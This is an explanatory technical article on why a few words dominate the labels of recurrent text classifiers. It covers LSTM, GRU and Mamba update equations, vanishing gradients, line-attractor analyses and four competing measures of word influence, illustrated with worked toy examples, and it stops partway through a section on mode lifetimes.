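# Why a few words dominate a recurrent text classifier, and how to measure the influence of each word

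## How a recurrent classifier reads a text, and four meanings of influence

Text classification assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a product review, or a topic for a news item. A recurrent classifier does this with a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads the text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it as a vector of numbers. When the text ends, a linear formula turns the final summary into a score for each label.

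A few words in a document largely determine the label a recurrent classifier assigns, and most of the others have almost no effect. This imbalance comes from the equations that update the classifier's summary of the text and from how training sets their parameters. Measuring a single word's influence is difficult, partly because people use "influence" for at least four different quantities.

A recurrent network is not strictly necessary for judging whether a review is favourable. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, point out that logistic regression on a bag of words (a count of which words occur, in any order) already does well. The count ignores word order, so it misses negation, treating the "good" in "not good" like any other "good". A recurrent network is sensitive to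 order because each update depends on the state left by the earlier words. This dependence also makes it hard to say how much any one word contributed.

### From words to a label

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, here mostly words and punctuation marks, and a lookup table then supplies a vector for each token. Training adjusts these vectors along with the model's other parameters. TensorFlow's *使用 RNN 进行文本分类* (a tutorial on text classification with RNNs) notes that after training on enough data, words of similar meaning usually have similar vectors.

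Write x_t for the vector of token t and T for the number of tokens. The network starts from a hidden state h_0, usually all zeros, and computes a new hidden state after each token:

```
h_t = F(h_(t-1), x_t)
```

The function F is the same at every step. In the plain RNN, or Elman network, it is

```
h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t-1) + b)
```

where W holds the weights on the new token, U the weights on the old state, and b a constant vector. The tanh function squeezes every entry into the range from −1 to 1. Stanford's *RNNs and LSTMs*, a set of lecture slides, adds a third matrix, V, which turns a hidden state into an output. A classifier needs that output only once, at the end:

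```
z_k = v_k · h_T
p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_C))
```

Here C is the number of classes, v_k (the row of V for class k) is the readout vector of class k, and z_k is the logit, or raw score, of that class. The second line, called softmax, converts the logits into probabilities. With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters, so one readout vector w and one logit z = w · h_T are enough. The label is positive when z is above zero.

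Course slides from Stanford (2022) present the final hidden state as the basic way to encode a sentence for classification. The usual design feeds word vectors into a recurrent layer, then passes the last state, h_T, through a linear layer and a softmax. Each word can therefore affect the label only through h_T, and the third word of a 160-word review does so after 157 further updates. A shift of h_T at right angles to w, however large, does not change the logit.

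A bidirectional network adds a second recurrent layer that reads the text from end to beginning, and the linear layer receives the final vectors of both directions joined into one. The first word of a review is then the most recent input to the backward layer, although it is still the oldest input to the forward layer. Other networks replace the last state with a weighted average of all the hidden states, computing the weights separately for each text. This is attention in its original form, as used in recurrent networks.

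### Gates: the LSTM and the GRU

The plain network pushes its entire state through U and tanh again at every token, important or not. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a separate memory vector, the cell state c_t, and gates that control what happens to it. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, give the equations, here with U for the weights on the old state:

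```
f_t  = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_(t-1) + b_f)        forget gate
i_t  = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_(t-1) + b_i)        input gate
o_t  = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_(t-1) + b_o)        output gate
c̃_t  = tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_(t-1) + b_c)     candidate value
c_t  = f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ c̃_t             cell state
h_t  = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)                       hidden state
```

The function σ gives values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate sets what fraction of each entry of the old cell state is kept at the current token. The candidate value is the new content, and the input gate sets how much of it is added to the cell state. Their product, i_t ⊙ c̃_t, is the token's write. The output gate sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state. Since the readout uses only h_T, the final cell state can hold information that the last output gate prevents from affecting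 the label.

All the gates depend on h_(t-1) as well as on x_t, so a word's write depends on the words before it. For example, the gates take different values for "good" after "not" than for "good" after "very". A word can therefore affect the outcome both through its own write and by changing the gates and candidates of later words. Some ways of scoring words measure only one of these effects.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell state. Its update gate u_t blends the old state h_(t-1) with a candidate state h̃_t, giving h_t = (1 − u_t) ⊙ h_(t-1) + u_t ⊙ h̃_t. A reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate.

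### State-space layers

A more recent family of recurrent layers drops the tanh around the state. The best known is Mamba, which Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, introduced as a selective state-space model. Its recurrence is

```
h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t
```

and the layer's output at each step is a projection of h_t by a further matrix, C_t. Earlier state-space models used the same A and B at every step, so they had no means of keeping one token and passing over the next. Gu and Dao made B_t, C_t and a step size Δ_t functions of the current token, and A_t depends on the token through Δ_t. The step size does the work of a gate. A large Δ_t, as Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, explain, makes the layer forget faster and gives the current token more weight, while a small one preserves the state and lets the token add very little.

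Gu and Dao tested the effect on a task called Selective Copying, in which a model has to reproduce certain tokens scattered at random intervals among filler. In an otherwise identical architecture the layer with fixed parameters reached 18.3% accuracy and the selective layer 97.0%. They also proved that in the simplest case, with one number of state per channel, A = −1 and B = 1, the recurrence becomes

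```
h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t-1) + g_t x_t,    g_t = σ(linear function of x_t)
```

This is nearly the GRU's blend, except that the gate depends only on the current input, not on the state. Real Mamba models are more complicated. *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) writes out the full layer, in which a short convolution first mixes each token with its immediate predecessors and a nonlinear function follows. The x_t that enters the recurrence is therefore not the raw word vector. A model with 370 million parameters stacks 48 such layers.

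The usual design works because training shapes the recurrent layer and the readout together. Without that joint training, the last state may be a poor summary for a classifier. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), classifiers trained on the raw final state of a frozen 130-million-parameter Mamba model predicted only the most common class. Their Matthews correlation, a measure of agreement on which chance scores zero, was 0.000.

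### Where recurrent networks are in use now, and the test data

Most text classification now uses transformers, in which every token can draw directly on the others instead of relying on a state passed along the text. Hasan, Saquer and Zhang (2025), in *Mental Multi-class Classification on Social Media*, compared transformers with LSTMs on 105,000 Reddit posts with seven labels. The transformer RoBERTa reached F1 scores of 91 to 99% across the classes. LSTMs with attention, using vectors from the transformer BERT, reached up to 97% and trained 2 to 3.5 times faster. The LSTMs with static word vectors learned nothing useful, probably because of the task or set-up, since such models have long done well on sentiment.

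Recurrence has returned in large language models. Lahoti and colleagues still call transformers the industry standard, but Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs*, describe mixtures of recurrent and attention layers as the leading design among the best open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and the Qwen and Nemotron families. The older design is also still used outside text. *Sensitivity Analysis of GRU, LSTM and Transformer Encoder in Classification of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) applies a linear classifier to the last state of six stacked GRU or LSTM layers, which process windows of 32 time steps.

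Most experiments on word influence in recurrent classifiers use a few public datasets:

- Yelp polarity: 560,000 training and 38,000 test reviews, 160 words long on average, with four or five stars counting as positive and one or two as negative.
- IMDB: 50,000 film reviews, all strongly for or against.
- Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST): 11,855 single sentences from film reviews, of which the two-class version uses 6,920 for training and 1,821 for testing.
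- AG News: news items to sort by topic.

Murdoch and Szlam's LSTM labelled 95.3% of the Yelp test reviews and 87.3% of the SST test sentences correctly, so these networks are competent.

### One review, token by token

Uneven influence is easiest to see in a single text. In *Evaluation of Input Importance in RNN Models*, Su Jianlin (苏剑林, 2017) trained a standard LSTM on Chinese reviews to a validation accuracy of around 90%, then scored each token by how much closer it brought the hidden state to its final position. One of the reviews is of a water-heating appliance. The buyer, who waited to use it before writing, says that it works well, is the same as one from a shopping mall, should be authentic, and heats water fast. The buyer gives it five stars.

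The review has 28 tokens, and their scores add up to 1. "Mall" (0.185), "authentic" (0.184), "good" (0.106) and "quite" (0.091) together account for 0.57 of the total. Nineteen tokens score within 0.05 of zero. The final full stop scores 0.078, more than twice the 0.032 for "five stars". "Fast" scores only 0.008, although words for speed rank highest in another of Su's reviews. "Only then", from the remark about waiting, scores −0.108, which means it moved the state further from its final value.

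Su remarks that the top-ranked words generally express strong feeling, which is true in most of the post's examples. "Mall" is an exception, even though it ranks at the top. Perhaps the network had learned that buyers who compare a product with shop goods tend to be satisfied, in which case "mall" is real evidence. Or perhaps "mall" moved the state in directions that don't affect the readout, and the label would have been the same without it. The distance between whole state vectors cannot distinguish these possibilities. Deleting the word and running the network again would help, but that measures something other than the distance.

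### Four quantities called influence

State movement is the distance the hidden state moves when the network reads a token, ‖h_t − h_(t-1)‖. It measures how much the network's memory changed at that step, and does not depend on the label or on later changes to the memory. Su's score is a related measure that counts only progress towards the final state.

Sensitivity measures how much the output would change if a token's vector were slightly different. It is the gradient of the logit with respect to that vector, ∂z/∂x_t, which people usually reduce to its length. Murdoch and Szlam list several earlier studies that scored words this way, using the training loss in place of the logit. The obvious worry is that texts differ by whole words rather than by slight changes to a vector.

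The removal effect of a token is the classifier's logit on the original text minus its logit after the token is deleted or replaced. It therefore depends on how the classifier responds to a different text, and it varies with what replaces the token.

A share is the part of the logit credited to one token when one splits the logit into a sum over all the tokens. Of the four meanings, only this one divides a particular output among the words that produced it. Murdoch and Szlam proposed such a split for the LSTM. Many different splits add up to the same logit, however, so that requirement alone does not determine the shares.

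These four meanings can give different results even in a toy network. Suppose the state is a single number, with h_t = tanh(h_(t-1) + x_t), and the logit is the final state. If the text is "excellent excellent", with x = 2 for each word, the state goes from 0 to 0.964 and then to 0.995.

| Quantity | First "excellent" | Second "excellent" |
|---|---|---|
| State movement | 0.964 | 0.031 |
| Sensitivity | 0.0007 | 0.0106 |
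| Removal effect (deletion) | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Share, credited in reading order | 0.964 | 0.031 |
| Share, averaged over both orders | 0.497 | 0.497 |

The first word has nearly all the influence when measured by state movement, but the second is about fourteen times as important when measured by sensitivity. Deleting either word changes little, because the remaining word is enough to produce nearly the same output. The two ways of dividing the logit between the words give different shares, although both sets add up to the same total. All these numbers are correct. The toy example is extreme because a real state has hundreds of entries and may not be this close to its ceiling, but reviewers do repeat themselves, so the situation is not unusual.

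Measurements of even one of the four kinds of influence can conflict. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) intervened on layers rather than words in the hybrid model Qwen3.5-9B while it looked up entries in a short list. When they removed one block of recurrent layers, the model still answered every question correctly, though its margin for the right answer fell by half. When they replaced the block's output at the final position with the output from a prompt about a different entry, the model gave that other entry's value in 99% of cases. Later attention layers had compensated for the missing block, but they did not correct the misleading output. Words may well behave the same way, so replacing a word could change the label even if deleting it does not.

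## What the update equations say about which words last

The LSTM's cell update, c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ c̃_t, is simple enough to expand all the way back to the first token. Let m_t = i_t ⊙ c̃_t stand for the write of token t, and start from c_0 = 0. Then c_1 = m_1, c_2 = f_2 ⊙ m_1 + m_2, and c_3 = f_3 ⊙ f_2 ⊙ m_1 + f_3 ⊙ m_2 + m_3. For a text of T tokens the pattern is

```
c_T = Σ_t (f_(t+1) ⊙ f_(t+2) ⊙ ... ⊙ f_T) ⊙ m_t
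```

The final cell state is therefore a sum with one term per token. Each term is the token's write multiplied by every later forget gate. The last token has no later gates, so its write is added in full. Murdoch and Szlam based one of their word scores on this sum.

A token can dominate the sum because its write is large, or because the later forget gates stay near 1 and preserve it. A token can also dominate by erasing what came before. If the forget gate is low when the network reads the token, everything written earlier shrinks, leaving less to counteract the new write.

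When an entry of the cell state is large, a single late word can reverse its sign only by erasing much of it through the forget gate, because the amount a word can write is limited. The input gate is below 1 and the candidate value lies between −1 and 1, so no token can add or subtract more than 1 in any entry, but the total accumulated over many tokens has no such limit. Suppose a long stretch of praise has brought one entry to 4. If the forget gate stays at 1, the strongest possible negative write lowers the entry to 3, which changes its tanh only from 0.999 to 0.995. With a forget gate of 0.1, the same write takes the entry to −0.6.

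An LSTM has separate gates for writing new content and erasing old content, so it can do either without the other. A GRU controls both with a single update gate, so giving the new content a weight of 0.8 cuts the weight of the old state to 0.2. The simplest form of Mamba has the same restriction.

### A four-word review

For example, suppose an LSTM with a single memory unit and gates fixed in advance reads the text "superb cast yet dull". The writes to memory for the four words are +0.9, +0.02, +0.05 and −0.7, and the forget gates at words two to four are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6.

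| Word | Write | Product of later forget gates | Surviving part |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | +0.90 | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.513 | +0.462 |
| cast | +0.02 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | +0.011 |
| yet | +0.05 | 0.6 | +0.030 |
| dull | −0.70 | (none) | −0.700 |

The surviving parts add up to c_4 = −0.1975. With the output gate and the readout both set to 1, the output is tanh(−0.1975) = −0.195, so the label is negative.

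"Superb" has a larger write than "dull", but the review is still classified as negative because nearly half of that write is gone by the end. Most of the loss happens at "dull", where the forget gate of 0.6 cuts the running total by 40%, from 0.8375 to 0.5025. "Dull" therefore moves the cell state by −1.035, of which −0.7 comes from writing and −0.335 from erasing. The erasing determines the label, since with a forget gate of 0.9 at "dull", the final cell state would have been +0.054 and the review would have been classified as positive.

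In the unrolled sum, the term for "dull" is −0.700 regardless of the forget gate's value at that word. The erasure appears only as a smaller term for "superb", so anyone who treats each term as its word's influence will underestimate words that act by erasing earlier ones.

Fixing the gates also ignores their dependence on h_(t-1) in a real LSTM, where "yet" might have caused the low forget gate at "dull". Suppose that without "yet" the gate at "dull" would have been 0.9. The final cell state would then be 0.9 × 0.875 − 0.7 = +0.0875, and the label would be positive. "Yet" would therefore have made the label negative, even though its surviving part is only +0.030, which favors a positive label. The sum is exact for the sentence the network read, but it does not predict the result if a word is removed.

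### How fast a write fades

Because the forget gates multiply, small differences between values near 1 become large over a long text. A constant forget gate of 0.9 keeps 12% of a write after 20 tokens, and one of 0.99 keeps 82%. After 160 tokens, the mean length of a Yelp review, a gate of 0.99 keeps 20%, while a gate of 0.9 keeps about five parts in a hundred million. A single token with a forget gate of 0.1 erases as much as about 229 tokens with gates of 0.99.

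These figures apply to one entry of the cell state. Each entry has its own gates, so one can hold a total over a whole review while another loses its contents within a few words.

To remember for about n steps, a unit needs a forget gate near 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for ten tokens and 0.99 for a hundred. After n steps, a little more than a third of what was written to the unit remains. Tallec and Ollivier (2018) derived the 1 − 1/n rule in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?* by asking what a recurrent network needs to handle input stretched in time, for instance by blanks inserted between the informative items. Neutral words between the evidence words of a review are similar padding.

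Their argument runs as follows. Treat the plain network as a discrete version of an equation in continuous time, then slow the input down by a constant factor α. The network that does the same job on the slower input obeys

```
h_t = α tanh(W x_t + U h_(t-1) + b) + (1 − α) h_(t-1)
```

which is no longer a plain network, because it carries part of the old state over without passing it through U and tanh. If the stretching varies along the sequence, α has to vary as well, and the network has to compute it from the input. A varying α of this kind is a gate. Tallec and Ollivier tested this on a task in which a network only has to recall the previous character. When they stretched the sequences evenly, networks with a constant α and networks with a gate both reached zero loss.

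The same arithmetic gives an untrained LSTM's initial memory. If inputs and states are centred on zero, the forget gate is about σ(b_f), where b_f is its bias. A bias of 0 gives 0.5, or a memory of about two tokens. The commonly recommended starting biases of 1 and 2 give 0.73 and 0.88, or only about four and eight tokens. A memory of 160 tokens needs a bias of about 5. Tallec and Ollivier therefore proposed drawing the biases at random so that the entries start with memories of many lengths. This helped substantially on artificial tasks with long gaps, but little or not at all where short gaps dominated.

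*Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026), a thesis, reviews two later analyses, one of which examined LSTMs with arbitrary weights. Both found that the forget gate is the main factor in how long the state retains information.

### Vanishing gradients

The plain network has no comparable sum, because the whole state goes through U and tanh at every token. What one can compute is how the logit responds to a slight change in an early word vector. The word at position t affects h_t, which affects h_(t+1), and so on up to h_T, so the chain rule gives a product:

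```
∂z/∂x_t = wᵀ J_T J_(T-1) ... J_(t+1) · diag(1 − h_t²) W

J_s = ∂h_s/∂h_(s-1) = diag(1 − h_s²) U
```

Each J_s is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of one state with respect to the state before it. The factor 1 − h_s² is the slope of the tanh, which equals 1 when an entry of h_s is zero and approaches 0 as the entry nears 1 or −1.

A product of many such matrices tends to shrink or grow exponentially. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) gives the standard proof. If U shrinks every vector to at most η times its length, for some η below 1, then each Jacobian does too, because the slope of the tanh never exceeds 1. After n tokens the gradient is at most ηⁿ times its original size. With η = 0.8, that is about 1% after 20 tokens. (The paper states the condition in terms of the largest eigenvalue of U, but its proof bounds the norm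 of U, which is usually larger, so the norm is the safer condition.) People call this shrinkage the vanishing gradient. The opposite case, the exploding gradient, requires a U that lengthens some vectors.

Sensitivity to earlier words can shrink even when U changes no lengths. In the toy network that read "excellent excellent", U was 1, but the sensitivity to the first word was one-fourteenth of the sensitivity to the second. The whole difference comes from one Jacobian, 1 − 0.964² = 0.07. The first "excellent" had pushed the state close to its upper limit, and the second pushed it further, to where the tanh is nearly flat.

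In the LSTM, the direct path from c_(t-1) to c_t has the derivative diag(f_t), which contains neither U nor the slope of a tanh. Indirect paths also exist, because h_(t-1) enters the gates and the candidate, but the direct path alone can carry an early word's influence through hundreds of tokens if the forget gates stay near 1. A plain network would need a U close to the identity and a state far from saturation to do the same in every direction, and it would then be unable to discard anything. This difference is the main reason plain networks favour late words more than gated ones do.

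The product also affects training. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the same Jacobians determine how a disturbance of the state travels forward and how the training signal travels back. When the product is tiny, an early word contributes almost nothing to the weight updates, so the network is unlikely to learn to use that word, even if it is useful.

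Le and Zuidema (2016), in *Quantifying the vanishing gradient and long distance dependency problem*, built a task that isolates the problem. Each "sentence" is a string of random numbers containing exactly one keyword, which is a number below 1,000. The label is the keyword's hundreds digit, so a classifier has to find the keyword and ignore the other numbers. They used networks that combine words along a random tree rather than from left to right, so the keyword's depth in the tree takes the place of its distance from the end. They trained each network on 10,000 sentences.

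The plain network did reasonably well on sentences of up to ten tokens, but on longer ones its accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as guessing. The version with LSTM-style gates stayed above 90% up to 30 tokens and remained better than guessing up to 70. When Le and Zuidema kept sentences between 21 and 30 tokens long and varied only the depth of the keyword, the plain network's accuracy dropped sharply beyond depth 3, and the gated network's beyond depth 8. So having more updates between the keyword and the output lowers accuracy, even when sentence length stays about the same.

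In the plain network, the gradient at the keyword started tiny and grew during training. At depth 10 it was eventually no longer especially small, but the network still did no better than guessing. Avoiding a tiny gradient is evidently not enough for a network to learn to use a distant word.

### A small gradient does not mean a forgotten word

A word can determine the label even when its gradient has vanished, as a network with one unit shows. Let h_t = tanh(2h_(t-1) + x_t), and let neutral words have x = 0. This network has two stable resting points, at +0.957 and −0.957. If the first word has x = +1 and twenty neutral words follow, the state settles at the upper point, and the gradient with respect to the first word is below 10⁻¹⁵. If the first word instead has x = −1, the state settles at −0.957, which reverses the label. The gradient is practically zero because slight changes to the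 first word have almost no effect on the final state.

Pascanu and colleagues describe the general case: when the product of Jacobians goes to zero, the state is close to converging on an attractor, a resting point it would have reached from anywhere nearby. A different word may send the state toward a different attractor. A plain network can therefore store an early word very securely, and the gradient vanishes because the storage is so secure. Le and Zuidema refer to a similar trade-off, which Bengio and colleagues described in 1994, between avoiding vanishing gradients and retaining information for a long time.

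Something like this seems to happen with real sentences. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, trained a plain network and an LSTM on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and gave both the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In the plain network, the gradients were large only in the clause about the plot. In the LSTM, they were large in the clause with "hate" and much smaller elsewhere. Both results fit the theory. But the plain network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, and when given only "though the plot is interesting", it classified the text as positive with high confidence. The first clause must therefore have decided the label despite its small gradients.

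Plain networks are more sensitive to late words and have trouble learning to use early ones, but a trained plain network can still rely on an early word. The two networks also had similar accuracy on the two-class task, at 85.0% for the plain network and 87.0% for the LSTM.

Evidence from deleting words supports the same conclusion about gating and does not have this weakness of gradients. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) found that LSTMs trained on the same treebank focused more clearly on sentiment words than a plain network did. The LSTMs also gave weight to an exclamation mark that the plain network ignored.

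### Is the weighted sum what makes an LSTM work?

The unrolled formula is true of every LSTM, but calling one of its terms "the write of token t" could still be misleading. The candidate value c̃_t depends on h_(t-1), so a token's write may contain a good deal of information about earlier words. *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum* (Levy, Lee and colleagues, 2018) tested this by removing parts of the LSTM and training what was left.

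They first made the candidate a linear function of the current token alone, so that each write carries only that token's content and the gates control how much of it to keep. Next they also removed the output gate. In a separate version, they kept the output gate but removed h_(t-1) from all the gates, which leaves the running sum in the cell as the only connection between one token and the next. Finally, they removed the gates from an LSTM, which leaves a plain recurrent network.

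| Network | Language modelling (perplexity, lower is better) | Question answering (F1) | Parsing (labelled attachment score) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 78.8 | 78.2 | 88.05 | 38.19 |
| Candidate from current token only | 76.0 | 77.2 | 88.49 | 37.84 |
| Same, without output gate | 78.5 | 77.9 | 88.31 | 38.36 |
| Candidate and gates from current token only | 82.9 | 77.2 | 87.96 | 36.98 |
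| No gates (plain network) | 126.1 | 66.5 | 84.61 | 26.52 |

The language-modelling column shows results for the larger of two configurations, and the question-answering column shows results for DrQA, one of two systems. In BiDAF, the other system, removing the gates lowered F1 by only about four points.

Making the candidate independent of context lowers performance by at most one point, and improves it on two of the four tasks. Removing the earlier state from the gates lowers performance slightly more. Removing the gates makes language modelling and translation far worse. The comparison favours the full LSTM, because Levy and colleagues kept settings that others had tuned for it. They changed only the plain network's learning rate in translation, which they lowered because its gradients exploded.

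These results are good evidence that a gated sum of separate word contributions is powerful enough for language tasks, but weaker evidence about what happens inside an ordinary LSTM. An ordinary LSTM may still use context-dependent writes, even though a network without them does about as well. Levy and colleagues also did not test text classification. The result probably carries over to sentiment, where even a bag of words does well, but that is a guess.

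The update equations also point to a built-in bias toward recent words. Once a token has written to the cell, its weight can only fall, because every later forget gate is below 1. Ordinary attention doesn't have this constraint. The weights in an LSTM also don't have to add up to 1, so ten words can all have weights near 1 in the same entry. In a GRU the weights cannot add up to more than 1, so a larger weight for one word leaves less for the others.

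### First-token attraction in Mamba

A Mamba layer has no tanh around its state, so its output is also a weighted sum over the tokens so far. In one channel, the coefficient of token j in the output at position l is

```
match(x_l, x_j) · Δ(x_j) · exp(−a [Δ(x_(j+1)) + ... + Δ(x_l)])
```

where match is a bilinear comparison of the two token vectors, Δ is the step size and a is a positive constant. The exponential does the job of the product of forget gates. Within a single layer the first token has therefore undergone the most decay, and one would expect it to count for the least.

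*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different result for many stacked layers. It treats depth as continuous time. Normalisation keeps every token vector at the same length, so each token moves over a sphere as it passes through the layers. The main theorem states that, for almost every starting arrangement, all the tokens converge exponentially fast on the first token's starting vector or on its exact opposite.

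The proof relies on the fact that information in a Mamba model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The first token has nothing before it and, under the theorem's assumptions, does not move. It therefore attracts the second token, the first two together attract the third, and so on. A token could come to rest elsewhere only at an unstable point, which almost no starting arrangement leads to.

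The assumptions are strong. The model has the same parameters at every depth, all channels share one step-size function and one decay constant, and the matrix used to compare tokens is symmetric and gives the first token a positive match with itself. The result concerns the limit of infinite depth. A second theorem lets the parameters change with depth if they converge exponentially fast, but it still assumes that all channels share the step-size function and decay constant.

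Nguyen and colleagues then tested for the effect in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a trained language model. They ran 170 samples of 16 tokens through it and examined 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer. They counted a channel as concentrating on the first token if that token's coefficient, averaged over all positions, exceeded 0.3. The share of such channels rose with depth, and in the last layers the first token dominated nearly all the others.

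This agrees with the theorem, but the test is limited. Sixteen tokens are too few for much of the decay that works against the first token in longer texts. The threshold of 0.3 comes from work on transformers, where attention weights add up to 1. Mamba's coefficients do not, so 0.3 does not mean a 30% share. The most important limitation is that both the theorem and the measurement concern deep language models, not classifiers. A classifier with one recurrent layer has no further layers over which the attraction could build up, and a large coefficient inside a layer does not show that a token affects the label.

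### The same equations, different memories

The update equations define what a network can do, but training determines which words get large writes and which forget gates stay open. Levy and colleagues plotted the weights that their simplified LSTM gave to each word in two of the tasks. In the language model, common function words faded quickly, while rare words that indicate the topic lasted over very long distances. In the parser, function words that help determine the syntax were more likely to last. The plots cover only a few examples, but because both tasks used the same architecture, they show that the formula itself does not favour "superb" over "the".

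The amount of training also matters. *Why and when should you pool?* (Maini, Kolluru and colleagues, 2020) measured the gradient of the loss with respect to each hidden state in bidirectional LSTMs that classify long IMDB reviews. After the first 500 reviews, the gradient in the middle of the text had fallen to around 10⁻⁶. In a version that started with a low forget-gate bias, the gradient in the middle was about 10⁻¹⁵ times the gradient at the ends.

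With further training, the gates opened and the gradients slowly recovered, unless the network fitted its training data first. A network trained on only 1,000 reviews fitted them almost perfectly while the gradient in the middle of a review was still about a thousandth of the gradient at the end. Maini and colleagues conclude that it had learned to label those reviews from their first and last few words, before its gates had learned to let anything through from the middle. An LSTM can keep a word for hundreds of tokens, but this one had too little training error left to learn to do so. How long a well-trained classifier keeps its evidence has to be measured.

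## How trained classifiers accumulate evidence from a few words

Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured how trained sentiment classifiers store evidence, and for how long. They trained four kinds of recurrent network to label reviews as positive or negative: the plain network, the LSTM, the GRU and the update-gate RNN, a simpler design with a single gate. They trained each kind on Yelp, IMDB and SST separately, and for each of the twelve combinations they analysed the network that did best on validation data. Their main example is the LSTM trained on Yelp.

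Plots of that LSTM's individual units over a review show no obvious pattern, but principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a cloud of points is most spread out, reveals one. Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied it to all the LSTM's hidden states on 1,000 test reviews and found that two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance. An untrained LSTM's states on the same reviews were spread over many more directions, so the concentration comes from training.

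In the plane of the top two directions, the state starts near the middle and drifts towards one end during a positive review and towards the other during a negative one. Words like "amazing" and "great" push it towards the positive end, words like "bad" and "horrible" push it towards the negative end, and neutral words barely move it.

To accumulate evidence, the network's state has to stay roughly where the last informative word left it, however many neutral words follow. This requires a resting point for every value the running total of evidence can take. If the network had only two resting points, one for each label, the state would move to one of them during a run of neutral words and no longer reflect how strong the evidence was.

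### A line of resting points

A fixed point is a state h* that the network leaves unchanged when the input is zero:

```
h* = F(h*, 0)
```

The average of all the word vectors is within 0.008 of zero, so a zero input is close to an average word, although no word's vector is exactly zero. Maheswaranathan and colleagues got the same results when they used the average instead of zero.

To find fixed points, they defined a measure of how far a state moves in one step,

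```
q(h) = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²
```

where N is the number of units. They started from a state that the network visits while reading and adjusted it by gradient descent to make q as small as possible. They counted the result as a fixed point if q fell below 10⁻⁸, then repeated the search from many other starting states. Most of these points are only approximately fixed, but a state that takes thousands of tokens to drift away is as good as fixed for a review of 200 words. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review, traces the method to Sussillo and Barak, who used it on small artificial tasks such as storing bits.

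For each architecture, the search found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lie along a single curve. The main direction of the curve matches the readout vector, so the state's position along the curve largely determines the logit. The curve is a line attractor, meaning that nearby states move toward it and can then stay anywhere along it.

To test whether the network stays near this curve when it reads reviews, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started it from randomly chosen states that it had visited on test reviews and ran it without input. The state almost stopped moving within a few steps, and often it was hardly moving at the start.

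### What one word leaves behind

Near a fixed point, one can replace the network's update with a linear one, which makes it possible to calculate the lasting effect of a single word. Write d_t = h_t − h* for the distance of the state from a fixed point. If d_(t-1) and x_t are small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

```
h_t ≈ F(h*, 0) + J_rec d_(t-1) + J_inp x_t
```

J_rec is the Jacobian of F with respect to the previous state, and J_inp is the Jacobian with respect to the input, both taken at the fixed point. Since F(h*, 0) is approximately h*, subtracting h* from both sides leaves

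```
d_t ≈ J_rec d_(t-1) + J_inp x_t
```

Starting from d_0 = 0 and applying this repeatedly, one gets d_1 = J_inp x_1, then d_2 = J_rec J_inp x_1 + J_inp x_2, and so on. A word that comes k tokens before the end therefore contributes

```
(J_rec)^k J_inp x
```

to the final state. This resembles the unrolled sum for the LSTM's cell state, with J_rec raised to the power k in place of the product of later forget gates. The linear version also covers the plain network, and J_rec includes the small changes in the gates that result from a small change in the state.

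To see what happens as k grows, one splits J_rec into eigenvectors. A right eigenvector r_a is a direction that J_rec rescales without turning, and the eigenvalue λ_a is the scaling factor. Any state can be written as a mixture of right eigenvectors, and the matching left eigenvector ℓ_a gives the amount of r_a in the mixture. The word's contribution becomes

```
(J_rec)^k J_inp x = Σ_a λ_a^k (ℓ_aᵀ J_inp x) r_a
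```

Each term, or mode, shrinks by its own factor at every token. If one eigenvalue is very close to 1 and the others are well below it, only the first term remains after enough tokens, and the word's lasting effect is (ℓ_1ᵀ J_inp x) r_1. Maheswaranathan and colleagues call the number in brackets the input projection. Its size measures how far the word eventually shifts the state along the line, and its sign gives the direction.

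A word's immediate effect can be very different from its lasting one. For example, take a network with two units, a readout of (1, 0), so that the logit is the first entry, and

```
J_rec = | 1   0.5 |
        | 0   0.5 |
```

The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5, with r_1 = (1, 0) and ℓ_1 = (1, 1). Suppose word A adds (1, −1) to the state and word B adds (0, 1).

| Tokens since the word | What remains of A | What remains of B |
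|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (0.25, −0.25) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| 10 | (0.001, −0.001) | (0.999, 0.001) |

Word A moves the state further than word B and immediately raises the logit by 1, but almost none of this effect remains ten tokens later. Word B has no immediate effect on the logit but eventually raises it by 1. The input projection is 0 for A and 1 for B, so it correctly ranks B higher when the words appear early in a text, while state movement ranks A higher.

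### How long the modes last in a real network

The size of a mode after k tokens is |λ|^k, which equals e^(−k/τ) with

```
τ = 1 / |ln |λ||
```

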